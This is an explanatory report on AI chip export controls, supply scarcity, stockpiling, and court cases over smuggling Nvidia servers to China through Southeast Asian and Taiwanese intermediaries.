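# Hoarded and Diverted AI Chips: Scarcity, Stockpiles and Black-Market Sale

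## The scenario and the rules behind it

AI chips are processors for training and running artificial intelligence models. The American company Nvidia designs most of the advanced ones, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes nearly all of them. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to send the most powerful chips to China and some other countries. Chinese demand has continued, and a black market meets part of it with chips brought into the country in breach of these export controls.

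Whoever holds such chips does not have to sell them straight away. One possible future risk is that holders wait until legal supply runs short and then sell bit by bit, to the very buyers whom the controls exclude. Five conditions would all have to hold:

1. Chips accumulate out of sight of the authorities that want to track them.
2. Legal supply becomes scarce, at least for the excluded buyers.
3. Holding the chips pays better than selling them at once, even after interest, storage, breakage and the risk of seizure.
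4. The holder releases them gradually, instead of selling the whole stock in one go or putting it to use.
5. The buyers can do something with the chips that the controls exist to prevent, such as training a powerful model for military purposes.

The first condition is documented. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags*, an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, that restricted Nvidia hardware drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts has ended up in China. Most of it is presumably running in data centres rather than in storage. Large reserves held for years for later sale remain conjecture, as does the chain as a whole.

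### Chips, servers and H100-equivalents

Most AI chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) traces the design back to graphics and gaming. Drawing a picture means doing the same small calculation for many points at once, and AI needs much the same thing because its core work is multiplying tables of numbers. The Nvidia models most often at issue are, from oldest to newest, the A100, the H100, the H200, and the B200 and B300 of the Blackwell generation.

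AI chips mostly reach buyers inside servers. A typical server holds eight chips, fast links between them, and the ordinary processors, memory and network cards that feed them data. An H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms and can draw about 10 kilowatts. Nvidia also sells its newest chips in racks of 72.

One server is enough to run many models but not to train a leading one. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a large model of 2024, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. An H100 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second in theory and perhaps 40% of that in practice, so a single chip would have needed roughly 3,000 years. Meta used up to 16,000 H100s at once. The chips in such a run constantly exchange results, so they must share a fast network. The same number scattered among a hundred small owners would be much less useful for training. Running a finished model for millions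 of people also takes thousands of chips, but these can be spread across many places.

Because chips differ so much in speed, analysts often count computing power in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s that would supply the same amount. A B200 counts as about 2.3 H100e based on its speed at 16-bit arithmetic, and the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia designed for China, counts as about 0.15. The measure is rough because it leaves out memory. An H200 does this arithmetic as fast as an H100 and so counts as 1, although its larger and faster memory makes it better at running models. US rules use a related measure, total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the operation. An H100 scores about 15,800.

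The terms diversion, resale, stockpile and hoarding are easy to confuse. Diversion is the redirection of legally bought chips to a place or user that the rules exclude. For example, a Malaysian company buys servers for its own data centre, then ships them to Shenzhen. Resale comes afterwards, when a Shenzhen trader sells those servers to a local AI firm. (Resale inside China does not itself break Chinese law, so many people call it a grey market.) A stockpile is any reserve of chips for later use or sale, and it can be innocent, like the spare servers a cloud company keeps in case of breakdowns. Hoarding is building up a stockpile in expectation of a shortage, as when the cloud company buys twice what it can use this year. In the scenario, somebody diverts chips, hoards them and resells them later.

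### US export controls since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, administers the controls. Policy has changed direction more than once.

- October 2022: BIS issued the first broad controls on 7 October. They covered advanced chips, the equipment for making them and supercomputing uses, according to National Law Review's *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying and Reinforcing the Restrictions*.
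- October 2023: Nvidia had designed slightly slower chips for China that escaped the first rule, and BIS changed the thresholds to catch them in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), effective 17 November. From that date exporters also needed a licence to supply Chinese companies' operations in other countries, a point that the bureau restated in BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).
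- April and July 2025: The Trump administration imposed a licence requirement on the H20, which Nvidia had built to fit under the 2023 thresholds. In July it reversed course, and in August it agreed to let sales go ahead in return for 15% of the revenue.
- December 2025: President Trump announced on 8 December that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, a date that *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) records.
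- January 2026: BIS turned the announcement into a rule on 15 January. Applications to send H200-class chips to China moved from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, and a 25% tariff took effect the same day.
- November 2026: An interim final rule, meaning one that takes effect before the public has commented on it, came into force on 19 November. It restricts remote access to chips abroad and adds a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand.

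The January rule makes China's supply of chips depend on there being enough for American customers. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets a ceiling of 21,000 TPP and a limit on memory bandwidth, which let through the H200 but not the Blackwell chips. Exporters have to certify that the exports will not delay any order from a customer in the United States. Their shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what they ship to American customers, and an independent American laboratory has to test samples before export. The law firm Pillsbury points out that the policy covers only exports from the United States, so chips from Taiwanese factories have to enter the United States first. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the easing could shrink the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54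 times. But if American customers had to wait for H200s, the licensed route to China would be among the first to close, and in the scenario holders start to sell during just such a shortage.

The November rule deals first with remote access, which means renting computing power in a data centre abroad. According to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*, the chip stays outside China and only its output crosses the border. This was lawful for years. BIS concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that its export regulations did not cover supplying computing capacity over a network, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

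Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a significant volume of computing to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places also count. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million TPP, which is about 760 H100s, or 95 servers, and roughly a twentieth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. Linked data centres that work as one are counted together, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting a cluster between two buildings. A data centre that takes on such customers after buying its chips needs a licence too, and those that already served them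 have 90 days to get one. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies.

The rule's other main part covers the movement of the chips themselves. BIS justified the new licence requirement for the five named countries by citing "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), companies with US headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports, and countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or further licence requirements. BIS also tightened the checks that chip factories must make on some designers, and formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that the government had never enforced. BIS (2026) attributed the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, an unusual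 origin for an export rule. The terms may still change, since comments are open until 19 January 2027 and Congress has further bills pending.

Under the November rule, licence applications and monthly reports should give BIS a better record of chips that go to Southeast Asia, which makes a new hidden stock harder to build. But the rule takes away much of Chinese firms' access to rented chips, which had been a lawful substitute for smuggled ones. It also leaves some data centres with hardware and no permitted tenant, and Nanos and colleagues note that a few operators are reportedly already trying to sell theirs.

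### China's own limits on imports

Chinese policy can keep out chips that the US has licensed for export. The Chinese government wants domestic firms to buy Chinese-made chips, above all Huawei's, and in 2025 it discouraged purchases of the H20 soon after Washington had allowed them again. It treated the H200 similarly. The first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, came only in August 2026, under import licences that Beijing grants case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) put each company's US-licensed allowance at up to 100,000 chips. Most of that allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

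By early November, hundreds of thousands of H200s were sitting idle in Hong Kong because Beijing had not given permission, according to the Russian trade outlet CNews' *Парадоксы мировой чиповой войны. Сотни тысяч дефицитных GPU Nvidia зависли в Гонконге* (2026). The stockpile formed without smuggling or speculation, and its location is public knowledge. Later that month, Nvidia stopped selling AI chips to China despite having US approval, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

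Chinese firms could also legally get Nvidia computing by renting it abroad or buying the weaker cards that US rules still allow. Downing (2026) reports in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that both were running short a week before the November rule. So the second condition, scarcity of legal supply, has at least begun to hold for Chinese buyers. It is much less clear how long the scarcity will last, because part of it is Beijing's choice. Beijing could decide to let chips in, and a large release from Hong Kong would hurt anyone holding H200s in the hope of a higher price.

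### The comparison with fissile material

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, propose that governments treat advanced AI chips "like we treat enriched uranium". They argue that both require intricate and costly manufacturing, and that the amount of computing power largely determines what an AI system can do, much as the amount of fissile material influences a weapon's yield. Chips are also physical objects, which inspectors can count. Hendrycks and colleagues would also have officials verify that old chips are scrapped, so that chips reported as destroyed do not go back on sale. The comparison fails in several ways, however. Manufacturers sell AI chips by the million, mostly for ordinary work such as search, advertising or drug research, and a single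 missing server does not pose the threat that a few missing kilograms of plutonium might. Chips also become obsolete much faster than plutonium decays. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit performance of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubles every 1.43 years, so the best chip available today would, after three years in storage, compete with chips about four times as fast. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years. Hendrycks and colleagues point out another difference, which makes chips easier to control than uranium, because manufacturers can build in features that check a chip's surroundings or lock it after tampering.

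## What makes chips scarce, and who buys ahead

An AI chip passes through several companies before it goes into a server, and one to three firms hold nearly the whole market at most of these steps. This makes production slow to expand and easy to interrupt. Buyers therefore have good reason to order more than they need today, and much of this buying ahead is legal.

### From design to finished chip

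*What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), a guide by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates from company accounts and media reports that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025. Nvidia sold about half of them, and its chips supplied over 66% of the computing power in use. Google came second, mainly with chips for its own data centres. Huawei, which relies on a separate manufacturing chain because of US controls, had about 6% of the chips in 2025.

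The other designers send their plans to TSMC, a foundry (a company that makes chips to other companies' designs). Counterpoint Research, a market research firm, put TSMC's share of the foundry market at 75% in the third quarter of 2026, with Samsung second at 6.4%. *On Sovereign Compute*, an essay by Ornn Compute, which publishes price indices for computing power, puts TSMC's share of the most advanced processors at about 90%. TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines to print the finest patterns on silicon, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes them.

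The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed it data at high speed. Counterpoint's figures for the second quarter of 2026 gave SK Hynix 50% of this market and Samsung 33% (SamMobile, 2026). Micron has nearly all the rest. By the end of 2025, memory made up about two-thirds of an AI chip's component costs, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026).

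Finally, TSMC joins the processor and memory in a step called advanced packaging. Its method, CoWoS, places them side by side on a thin layer of silicon that carries the wiring between them. Ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections into the space.

Output can grow only as fast as the slowest of these steps, and the slowest step changes. In late 2024 and early 2025 it was packaging, because Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together took nearly all of TSMC's packaging capacity. TSMC then expanded, and memory became the bottleneck, which Epoch AI expects to last through 2027. Production of the processors themselves has limited output less, because these four companies used only about 11% of the world's leading-edge wafers in 2024 and 2025 and could outbid phone and computer makers for more. They will have less room to do so as AI takes a larger share of the newest production lines.

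### Demand that outruns supply

The present worldwide shortage comes from demand. In December 2025 a Micron executive described the memory market as "the most significant disconnect between demand and supply" in 25 years in the industry. Rental prices have been more mixed. According to the consultancy BCG, an hour on an H100 cost around $8 at the peak in early 2024, $1.96 in late 2025 and $2.64 by April 2026. Older chips normally get cheaper, but *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) reported that rents were rising even for the Hopper generation (the H100 and H200), by then almost two generations old.

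Demand seems to have stayed ahead since then. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) summarised an analysis in which demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process, was growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) described continued supply constraints in September for the processes used to make AI chips. Counterpoint expects foundries to stay busy into 2027.

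However, TrendForce's February *HBM Industry Analysis* (2026) described supply and demand for high-bandwidth memory as converging, partly because inventories had grown. The August edition called 2026 a pause in memory prices and forecast a sharp rise in 2027. The two forecasts are compatible because a stock of memory built up in 2025 can hide a shortage for a few quarters.

Shortages hurt the largest buyers least. According to Epoch AI, the five biggest cloud companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Some major customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines. Start-ups and universities cannot do that, so they have to buy what is left at the going rate.

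A shortage of this kind builds up over months. It could end about as quickly if AI companies' revenue disappointed and they cut their orders; H100 rental prices fell by three-quarters in less than two years. Throughout the shortage, factories have been making more chips than ever. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. Chips are therefore far more plentiful than a year earlier, but still scarce relative to demand.

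### Export controls

Export controls make chips scarce in one country without reducing how many are made. Buyers elsewhere may gain, since the chips that Chinese firms cannot buy go to the next customer in line. The result so far is lopsided, with 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ending up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, according to the import data in Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

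This scarcity can start overnight and, at least on paper, end almost as quickly, as the 2025 reversals over the H20 showed. A trader who holds chips for Chinese buyers can therefore lose money if either the US or the Chinese government announces a change in policy.

In the longer run the shortage depends on what China can make. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which runs on Huawei's own chips, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. High-bandwidth memory is especially hard to get because US controls cut off the Korean suppliers at the end of 2024. CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, raised its share of the general memory market from 4% to 10% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share*. But ordinary memory is easier to make than the high-bandwidth memory that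 AI chips need, so CXMT's growth is only a rough guide to when Chinese chipmakers will have enough of it.

### A war or blockade in Taiwan

Most of TSMC's factories are in Taiwan, roughly 100 miles from the Chinese mainland. A war or blockade could stop nearly all production of advanced AI chips, for both American and Chinese customers. SK Hynix would still make memory in Korea and ASML would still build machines in the Netherlands, but no other company could package chips at close to TSMC's scale.

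Ornn Compute expects a disruption at any of the main suppliers to spread through the whole chain within weeks. Servers already in transit would keep arriving for a while, but after that the world would have only the chips it already had. The length of the shortage would depend on the damage. TSMC could presumably restart soon after a short blockade, but replacing destroyed factories would take years. Its first plant in Arizona took more than three years from the start of construction to mass production, in peacetime and with the company's Taiwanese engineers on hand.

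Ornn Compute cites a confidential 2022 McKinsey report for the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, which estimated that losing Taiwan's chips would cut economic output by about 11% in the United States and 16% in China. Bloomberg Economics estimated that a conflict over Taiwan would cost the world over $10 trillion. It is hard to derive a price for AI chips from these figures because they describe whole economies. New supply would almost vanish, but in a depression of that size many AI customers would have much less to spend. Governments would probably buy at any price, and they might also requisition chips they found in a warehouse.

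### An agreed limit on production

Governments could also deliberately limit chip production under an international agreement to slow or halt the development of the most capable AI, though no such agreement exists. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight detailed proposals for one, two of which include caps on chip production. Koopmanschap and Barten, of the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, think a complete halt is technically feasible because there are so few foundries, packaging plants, memory makers and lithography suppliers to supervise. They set aside the legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, which are likely to be harder.

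A treaty limit would affect buyers in every participating country, and buyers elsewhere if the treaty covered all of TSMC, the memory makers and ASML. It would last as long as the parties kept to it. But it would almost certainly arrive slowly, because governments negotiate for months or years, often in public. Every company that followed the talks would have a reason to place large orders before the treaty was signed. A long negotiation could therefore create stockpiles that inspectors would later have to find. How serious this problem would be depends on the treaty's terms.

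### How quickly a hidden stock shrinks in importance

Suppose somebody hides 3% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, or about 600,000 H100e out of 20 million. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of about this size for everything smuggled into China by that date, although most of those chips are presumably in use. If the world stock doubles every year, it quadruples in two years, and the hidden share falls to 3% ÷ 4 = 0.75%. If production stops, the share stays near 3%. In general, a stock that starts with share *s* has share *s* ÷ *gᵗ* after *t* years, where *g* is the factor by which the world stock grows each year.

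| What happens to the world stock | After one year | After two years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Production stops | 3% | 3% |
| Yearly output stays at its 2025 level | 1.8% | 1.3% |
| Stock doubles every year | 1.5% | 0.75% |
| Stock grows 2.5 times every year | 1.2% | 0.48% |
| Stock triples every year, as in 2025 | 1.0% | 0.33% |

Annual doubling is slower than the current rate of growth. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported on 29 October 2026 that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. This rate describes new supply, and the total stock can grow at a different rate. About 13 million of the 20 million H100e arrived during 2025. If additions grow 2.5 times a year from there, 33 million will arrive in 2026 and 83 million in 2027, bringing the total to about 137 million and reducing the hidden share to 0.44%. A hoard's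 share of the total would therefore fall by around 85% in two years, compared with 75% if the total doubled each year.

The growth rate may be slowing. An earlier Epoch AI dataset showed the total growing about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Growth shows some signs of slowing further since 2024, but Epoch AI notes that these signs are not statistically significant and may only reflect the gap before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, reaches customers in volume.

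Two simplifications in the table partly favour the hoarder's rivals. According to the method notes for Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the stock figures count chips on delivery, before they are installed, and ignore retirements. Retirements hardly matter while the stock is growing this fast, but they would after a halt. If a tenth of the working chips wore out each year while the hidden ones sat unused and intact, the hidden share would rise from 3% to about 3.7% in two years.

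The second row of the table is the most useful for judging an agreed limit. Freezing output at its 2025 level would still bring 13 million H100e to market every year, and the hidden share would fall by more than half in two years. Production would have to fall far below that level for a hoard to keep its share. Of the four routes to scarcity, only a stoppage in Taiwan or a very strict agreement would cut production that much worldwide. Strong demand raises prices without cutting production, so an owner could profit from a stockpile that no longer mattered to anyone else.

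Under export controls, a stockpile should be compared with the computing power of the restricted country rather than the world total. The same 600,000 H100e would have been about 30% of all the computing power in China at the end of 2025. If China lost its other sources of chips, a reserve of that size would remain important to Chinese buyers however many chips American companies installed. A stockpile therefore matters strategically only when new supply slows, either for the world or for the buyers the holder means to serve.

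One objection to measuring by share is that some dangerous uses may need a fixed amount of computing power. The hidden stock of 600,000 H100e is about as much as xAI, one of the leading American developers, had at the end of 2025. Its holder could use it at any later date to train a model that would have been strong in 2025, but would not keep up with the leading developers. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, and its computing power was growing about fourfold a year. After two more years at that pace, the hidden stock would equal about 2% of OpenAI's total, down from about a third.

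### Chinese purchases before the controls

Chinese firms have bought heavily before new controls, but sales totals can overstate the stockpiling. The H800 was one of the slower chips that Nvidia sold in China until the October 2023 rule. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 7,000 H800s in the first quarter of that year, 32,000 in the second and 57,000 in the third. Most of this rise probably came from Nvidia's growing output, because sales of the standard H100 grew nearly as fast between the second and third quarters, by 72% compared with 76% for the H800.

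The H20 purchases were much larger. Between the chip's launch in 2024 and the ban in April 2025, China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, or around 220,000 H100e. That sum covers everything Chinese firms bought, and nobody has published a measurement of how much went into storage. Sales accelerated from about 139,000 chips in the first quarter of 2024 to 325,000 in the last, and the total implies that roughly half a million more followed between January 2025 and the ban. Fear of a ban was surely one reason. Another was a surge in demand for chips to run R1, the model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released that January.

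Memory is the clearest case of buying ahead. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory, worth about $1.4 billion, to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, just before new US controls cut off these sales. That volume is hard to explain by ordinary use.

Much of this memory was probably for Huawei, which had a reserve of processors to use with it. Huawei could not legally order AI chips from TSMC, but until late 2024 it obtained TSMC-made dies (the bare pieces of silicon that become processors) through another company. Estimates published in 2025 put the number at two to three million. In each of the first three quarters of 2024, Huawei sold about 100,000 of its Ascend 910B chips, which contain one die, and 12,500 of the 910C, which contain two. That is 125,000 dies a quarter, so even if all of them came from TSMC, two million would have lasted four years. Huawei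 has since moved to the 910C, and at half a million of those a year, the reserve would last two to three years.

The memory would run out before the dies. A 910C needs eight stacks, so Samsung's December shipment was enough for about 875,000 chips, while the dies would make between 1 and 1.5 million. Huawei was drawing down its reserve to keep production going. It had stockpiled as a precaution, having lost suppliers before and expecting to lose more. This is the nearest real example of a large stock that its owner releases gradually. Unlike the hoarder in the scenario, who would hold finished chips for whoever paid most, Huawei used its stock to make its own products.

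### Idle chips in America and elsewhere

American companies also buy ahead, mostly by reserving capacity. BCG reports that customers have committed to roughly 92% of new data-centre capacity before it is built, and that only 1% of existing space is vacant. Yet some of the chip clusters that businesses rent or own run at as little as 5% of capacity. A company that reserves too little may be unable to train its next model or serve its customers, which can cost more than an idle cluster. Every firm reasons this way, and their precautions make the shortage worse. TrendForce found the same effect in consumer electronics, where television and computer makers had tightened supply even on some older production lines by buying ahead.

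Far more chips are idle only because installation takes time. Epoch AI estimates that 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were running. The range depends on whether chips take one quarter or two to go from sale to use. Customers had paid for the other 4 to 8 million, about seven to thirteen times the hidden stock in the example above, but could not yet use them. Some were still with server makers, because Nvidia may record a sale before the final customer takes delivery. Others were waiting for buildings or electricity. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in late 2025 that the company had chips in inventory that it could not plug in. Installation can be quick when a site is ready. The cloud company CoreWeave needed about three months in May 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year.

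The H200s that piled up in Hong Kong in 2026 were also delayed, in this case by the Chinese government. Such innocent stocks make hoarding harder for an inspector to detect, because a crate of servers looks the same whether its owner is waiting for an electrical transformer or for a higher price. An owner who wanted to hoard could plausibly blame the electricity company for about a year.

Speculation is the hardest motive to find. H100 rents rose by about 35% between late 2025 and April 2026, so someone who held chips back over those months might have sold them for more. But a legal owner could have rented the chips out in the meantime and still owned them when prices rose. Storing chips unused makes more sense for an owner who cannot safely switch them on or has no buyer yet, which describes some smugglers better than it does cloud companies. The legal buyers described here all seem to have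 wanted the chips, or the parts, for their own operations.

### Government reserves

Governments have also started to secure computing power in advance. Ornn Compute describes this as stockpiling and compares it with the reserves built after earlier scares over oil and rare earths. Its examples include an Indian national pool of more than 38,000 chips and a Canadian programme worth $2 billion. "Stockpiling" is too strong a word for these programmes. India rents its chips to researchers and companies at subsidised prices, and even if all 38,000 were H100s, they would have been about 0.2% of the world stock at the end of 2025.

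Locking chips away for an emergency, as governments do with oil, would be a poor use of them while production is growing. Stored oil is just as useful after ten years, but at current growth rates a stockpile of unused chips would lose most of its share of the world's AI computing power within two years. A government worried about Taiwan would do better to rent out its chips under contracts that let it take them back in a crisis. It would have nearly the same protection and collect rent in the meantime.

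## How chips reached restricted buyers: the court cases

Most of the detailed public knowledge about AI chip smuggling comes from criminal cases. US prosecutors charged seventeen people in six investigations between January 2025 and mid-November 2026, according to the *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026). Taiwan and Singapore have brought cases of their own. A few defendants have pleaded guilty, which settles the facts in their own cases, but almost everything else is an allegation that no court has tested yet.

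### The common pattern

In a typical case, a company that looks like an ordinary customer orders servers, supposedly for its own use, in a country to which American firms can sell freely. After the servers arrive, somebody ships them on to mainland China or Hong Kong. David Rybicki, a K&L Gates lawyer who defends companies in export cases, describes the same two-step route in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) and says that it supplies Russian buyers as well as Chinese ones. For AI chips, the intermediate country has usually been Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, and sometimes Taiwan or Japan.

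Before the November 2026 rule, sales to these Southeast Asian countries generally needed no licence unless the buyer belonged to a Chinese company. So the legality of a sale often depended on whether the buyer told the truth about who would use the chips, and the seller had to judge that mostly from documents.

Investigators usually discover chip smuggling late. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for chips that prove their location by radio, points out that export controls govern sales but do not check where chips end up. In the California cases it discusses, investigators pieced the route together from shipping and payment records months or years afterwards. Rybicki likewise says that most such investigations take years. The cases now in court therefore mostly concern the trade of 2023 to 2025, and the public record contains much less about what smugglers have done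 since.

### The Supermicro case

The largest case involves servers made by Supermicro, a Californian company that builds Nvidia's chips into finished machines. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, who co-founded the company and sat on its board, Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, an unnamed company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of Supermicro servers in 2024 and 2025 and claimed to be their end user. Prosecutors allege that the three defendants directed this company's orders and arranged for servers to be sent on to China. The equipment included H200 and B200 chips, according to *US Charges Three Men Over Alleged $2.5 Billion Nvidia Server Diversion*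 (Faisal, 2026).

The March announcement gives $2.5 billion as the value of the servers bought, though news reports often call it the amount smuggled. Prosecutors expressly say that at least $510 million worth reached China between late April and mid-May 2025. They clearly believe that more went at other times, but they don't say how much of the remaining $2 billion did. At $550,000 each, roughly the American factory price of a newer B300 server, $510 million would buy about 930 servers containing 7,400 chips in total, and more if the servers were cheaper.

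Prosecutors allege that the defendants set out thousands of non-working replica servers where the Southeast Asian company was supposed to be keeping the ones it had bought. Supermicro's compliance staff audited the company in August 2025, and US Commerce Department inspectors came later. By then, according to the indictment, the real servers had already left for China. The alleged scheme suggests that counting servers in a warehouse is not enough to establish that the chips are there.

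On 8 December 2026 prosecutors unsealed a superseding indictment, which replaced the original and added a defendant, the Chinese businessman Shuwei Shao. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), the group diverted servers on behalf of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, Megaspeed's customers and others. Shao allegedly paid for the servers, coordinated their shipment to China and used his own companies to hide who the orders were for.

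One of those companies develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). Prosecutors also say some of the Chinese customers, including a large conglomerate, had ties to the military. This is the most direct allegation so far that smuggled chips reached the kind of buyer the controls are mainly meant to stop. What the customers ran on the chips is not publicly known.

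Supermicro put a compliance hold on Megaspeed in late February 2025, but messages quoted in the indictment suggest that the hold achieved little because Liaw, one of the company's most senior people, worked around it. He allegedly asked Sun to have a Japanese company order more than 1,000 servers for Shao, and told him that Megaspeed was the real buyer, according to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026). A thousand servers usually hold 8,000 chips, half as many as Meta used at once to train Llama 3.1 405B.

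Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to conspiring to violate the export control laws. His plea establishes only his own part. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial, while Chang and Shao are fugitives. Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro, which blames "three rogue individuals" for getting round its checks, according to The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026).

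### Other cases in the United States

A smaller case from Texas has the firmest proof. On 8 December 2025, federal prosecutors in Houston announced that they had broken up a network that exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. Businessman Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, had already pleaded guilty that October. Prosecutors charged two other men separately, and the authorities seized more than $50 million in chips and cash. Because the $160 million includes failed attempts, the amount that reached China must be lower. The announcement came on the same day as President Trump's decision to allow H200 sales.

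A larger and more recent indictment concerns Earthmade Computer, a server business in California. Officers arrested its owner on 1 October 2026. Prosecutors allege that more than $300 million worth of servers went to China through Malaysia and Singapore, with false paperwork about who would use them. According to Rajaraman and colleagues, the servers contained A100s, H100s, and RTX 4090 and 5090 cards. The RTX cards are gaming products that are powerful enough to fall under the controls but much less suited to training large models, so the dollar total is hard to convert into a number of AI chips.

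In an earlier case, prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two Chinese nationals in August 2025 with shipping Nvidia chips to China through freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia. The operation was small but allegedly lasted nearly three years, from October 2022, the month of the first broad controls, to July 2025.

Many smuggling attempts fail. In a Florida case, prosecutors said a group using a sham property company got 400 A100s, a model Nvidia launched in 2020, to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped the group's two more ambitious attempts, one involving ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers with H100s and the other involving fifty H200s.

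Another group seems to have delivered nothing. In March 2026 the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring* announced charges against three men accused of planning to send chips to China through Thailand. Gerut recounts from court records that they allegedly ordered 750 servers for $170 million in October 2023, about 600 of which would have needed a licence for export to China. A supplier's compliance checks stopped that order, and a second order, for 500 servers, also fell through. In their messages the men discussed what the chips were worth in China and how to persuade suppliers that the users were in Thailand.

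Because of these failures, the total of the sums in indictments is not a reliable measure of deliveries. It can overstate them, since prosecutors can charge a conspiracy even if no chips arrive. It also leaves out everyone who was never caught, and the two errors may differ in size.

### Cases in Taiwan and Singapore

The Taiwanese case involves newer chips. On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in the port city of Keelung announced the indictment of nine people over the illegal export of servers with B300s. In the prosecutors' account, summarised in *倒卖B300*, an investigation by the Chinese business magazine Caijing (财经杂志), one company posed as the end user and bought the servers from Supermicro in three batches, with money from another company. The servers then went to China, either directly from Taiwan or through another country, with a company in Japan as a transit point. The B300 only began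 shipping in volume in the second half of 2025, so this trade must have continued after most of the deals in the American cases.

The prosecutors also allege that senior staff at Nvidia's Taiwan branch and at Supermicro's Taiwanese subsidiary helped the purchases go through. Nvidia requires approval and a declaration of use for such orders, and it inspects the sites for larger orders, so an insider could be very useful to a smuggler. No court has ruled on the allegation.

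Breaching American export rules is not in itself a crime in Singapore, so prosecutors there approach such cases differently. In February 2025 they charged three men with fraud, alleging that the men had lied to suppliers about the final destination of servers worth about $390 million. The government said the servers, which had gone to Malaysia, might contain Nvidia chips.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed began in 2023 as an offshoot of a Chinese gaming company and within two years became one of Nvidia's larger customers in Southeast Asia. It said it ran data centres outside China and rented out their computing power. Chinese firms could lawfully rent from it until the November 2026 rule, so having Chinese customers did not prove wrongdoing. The question was whether the chips stayed in its data centres.

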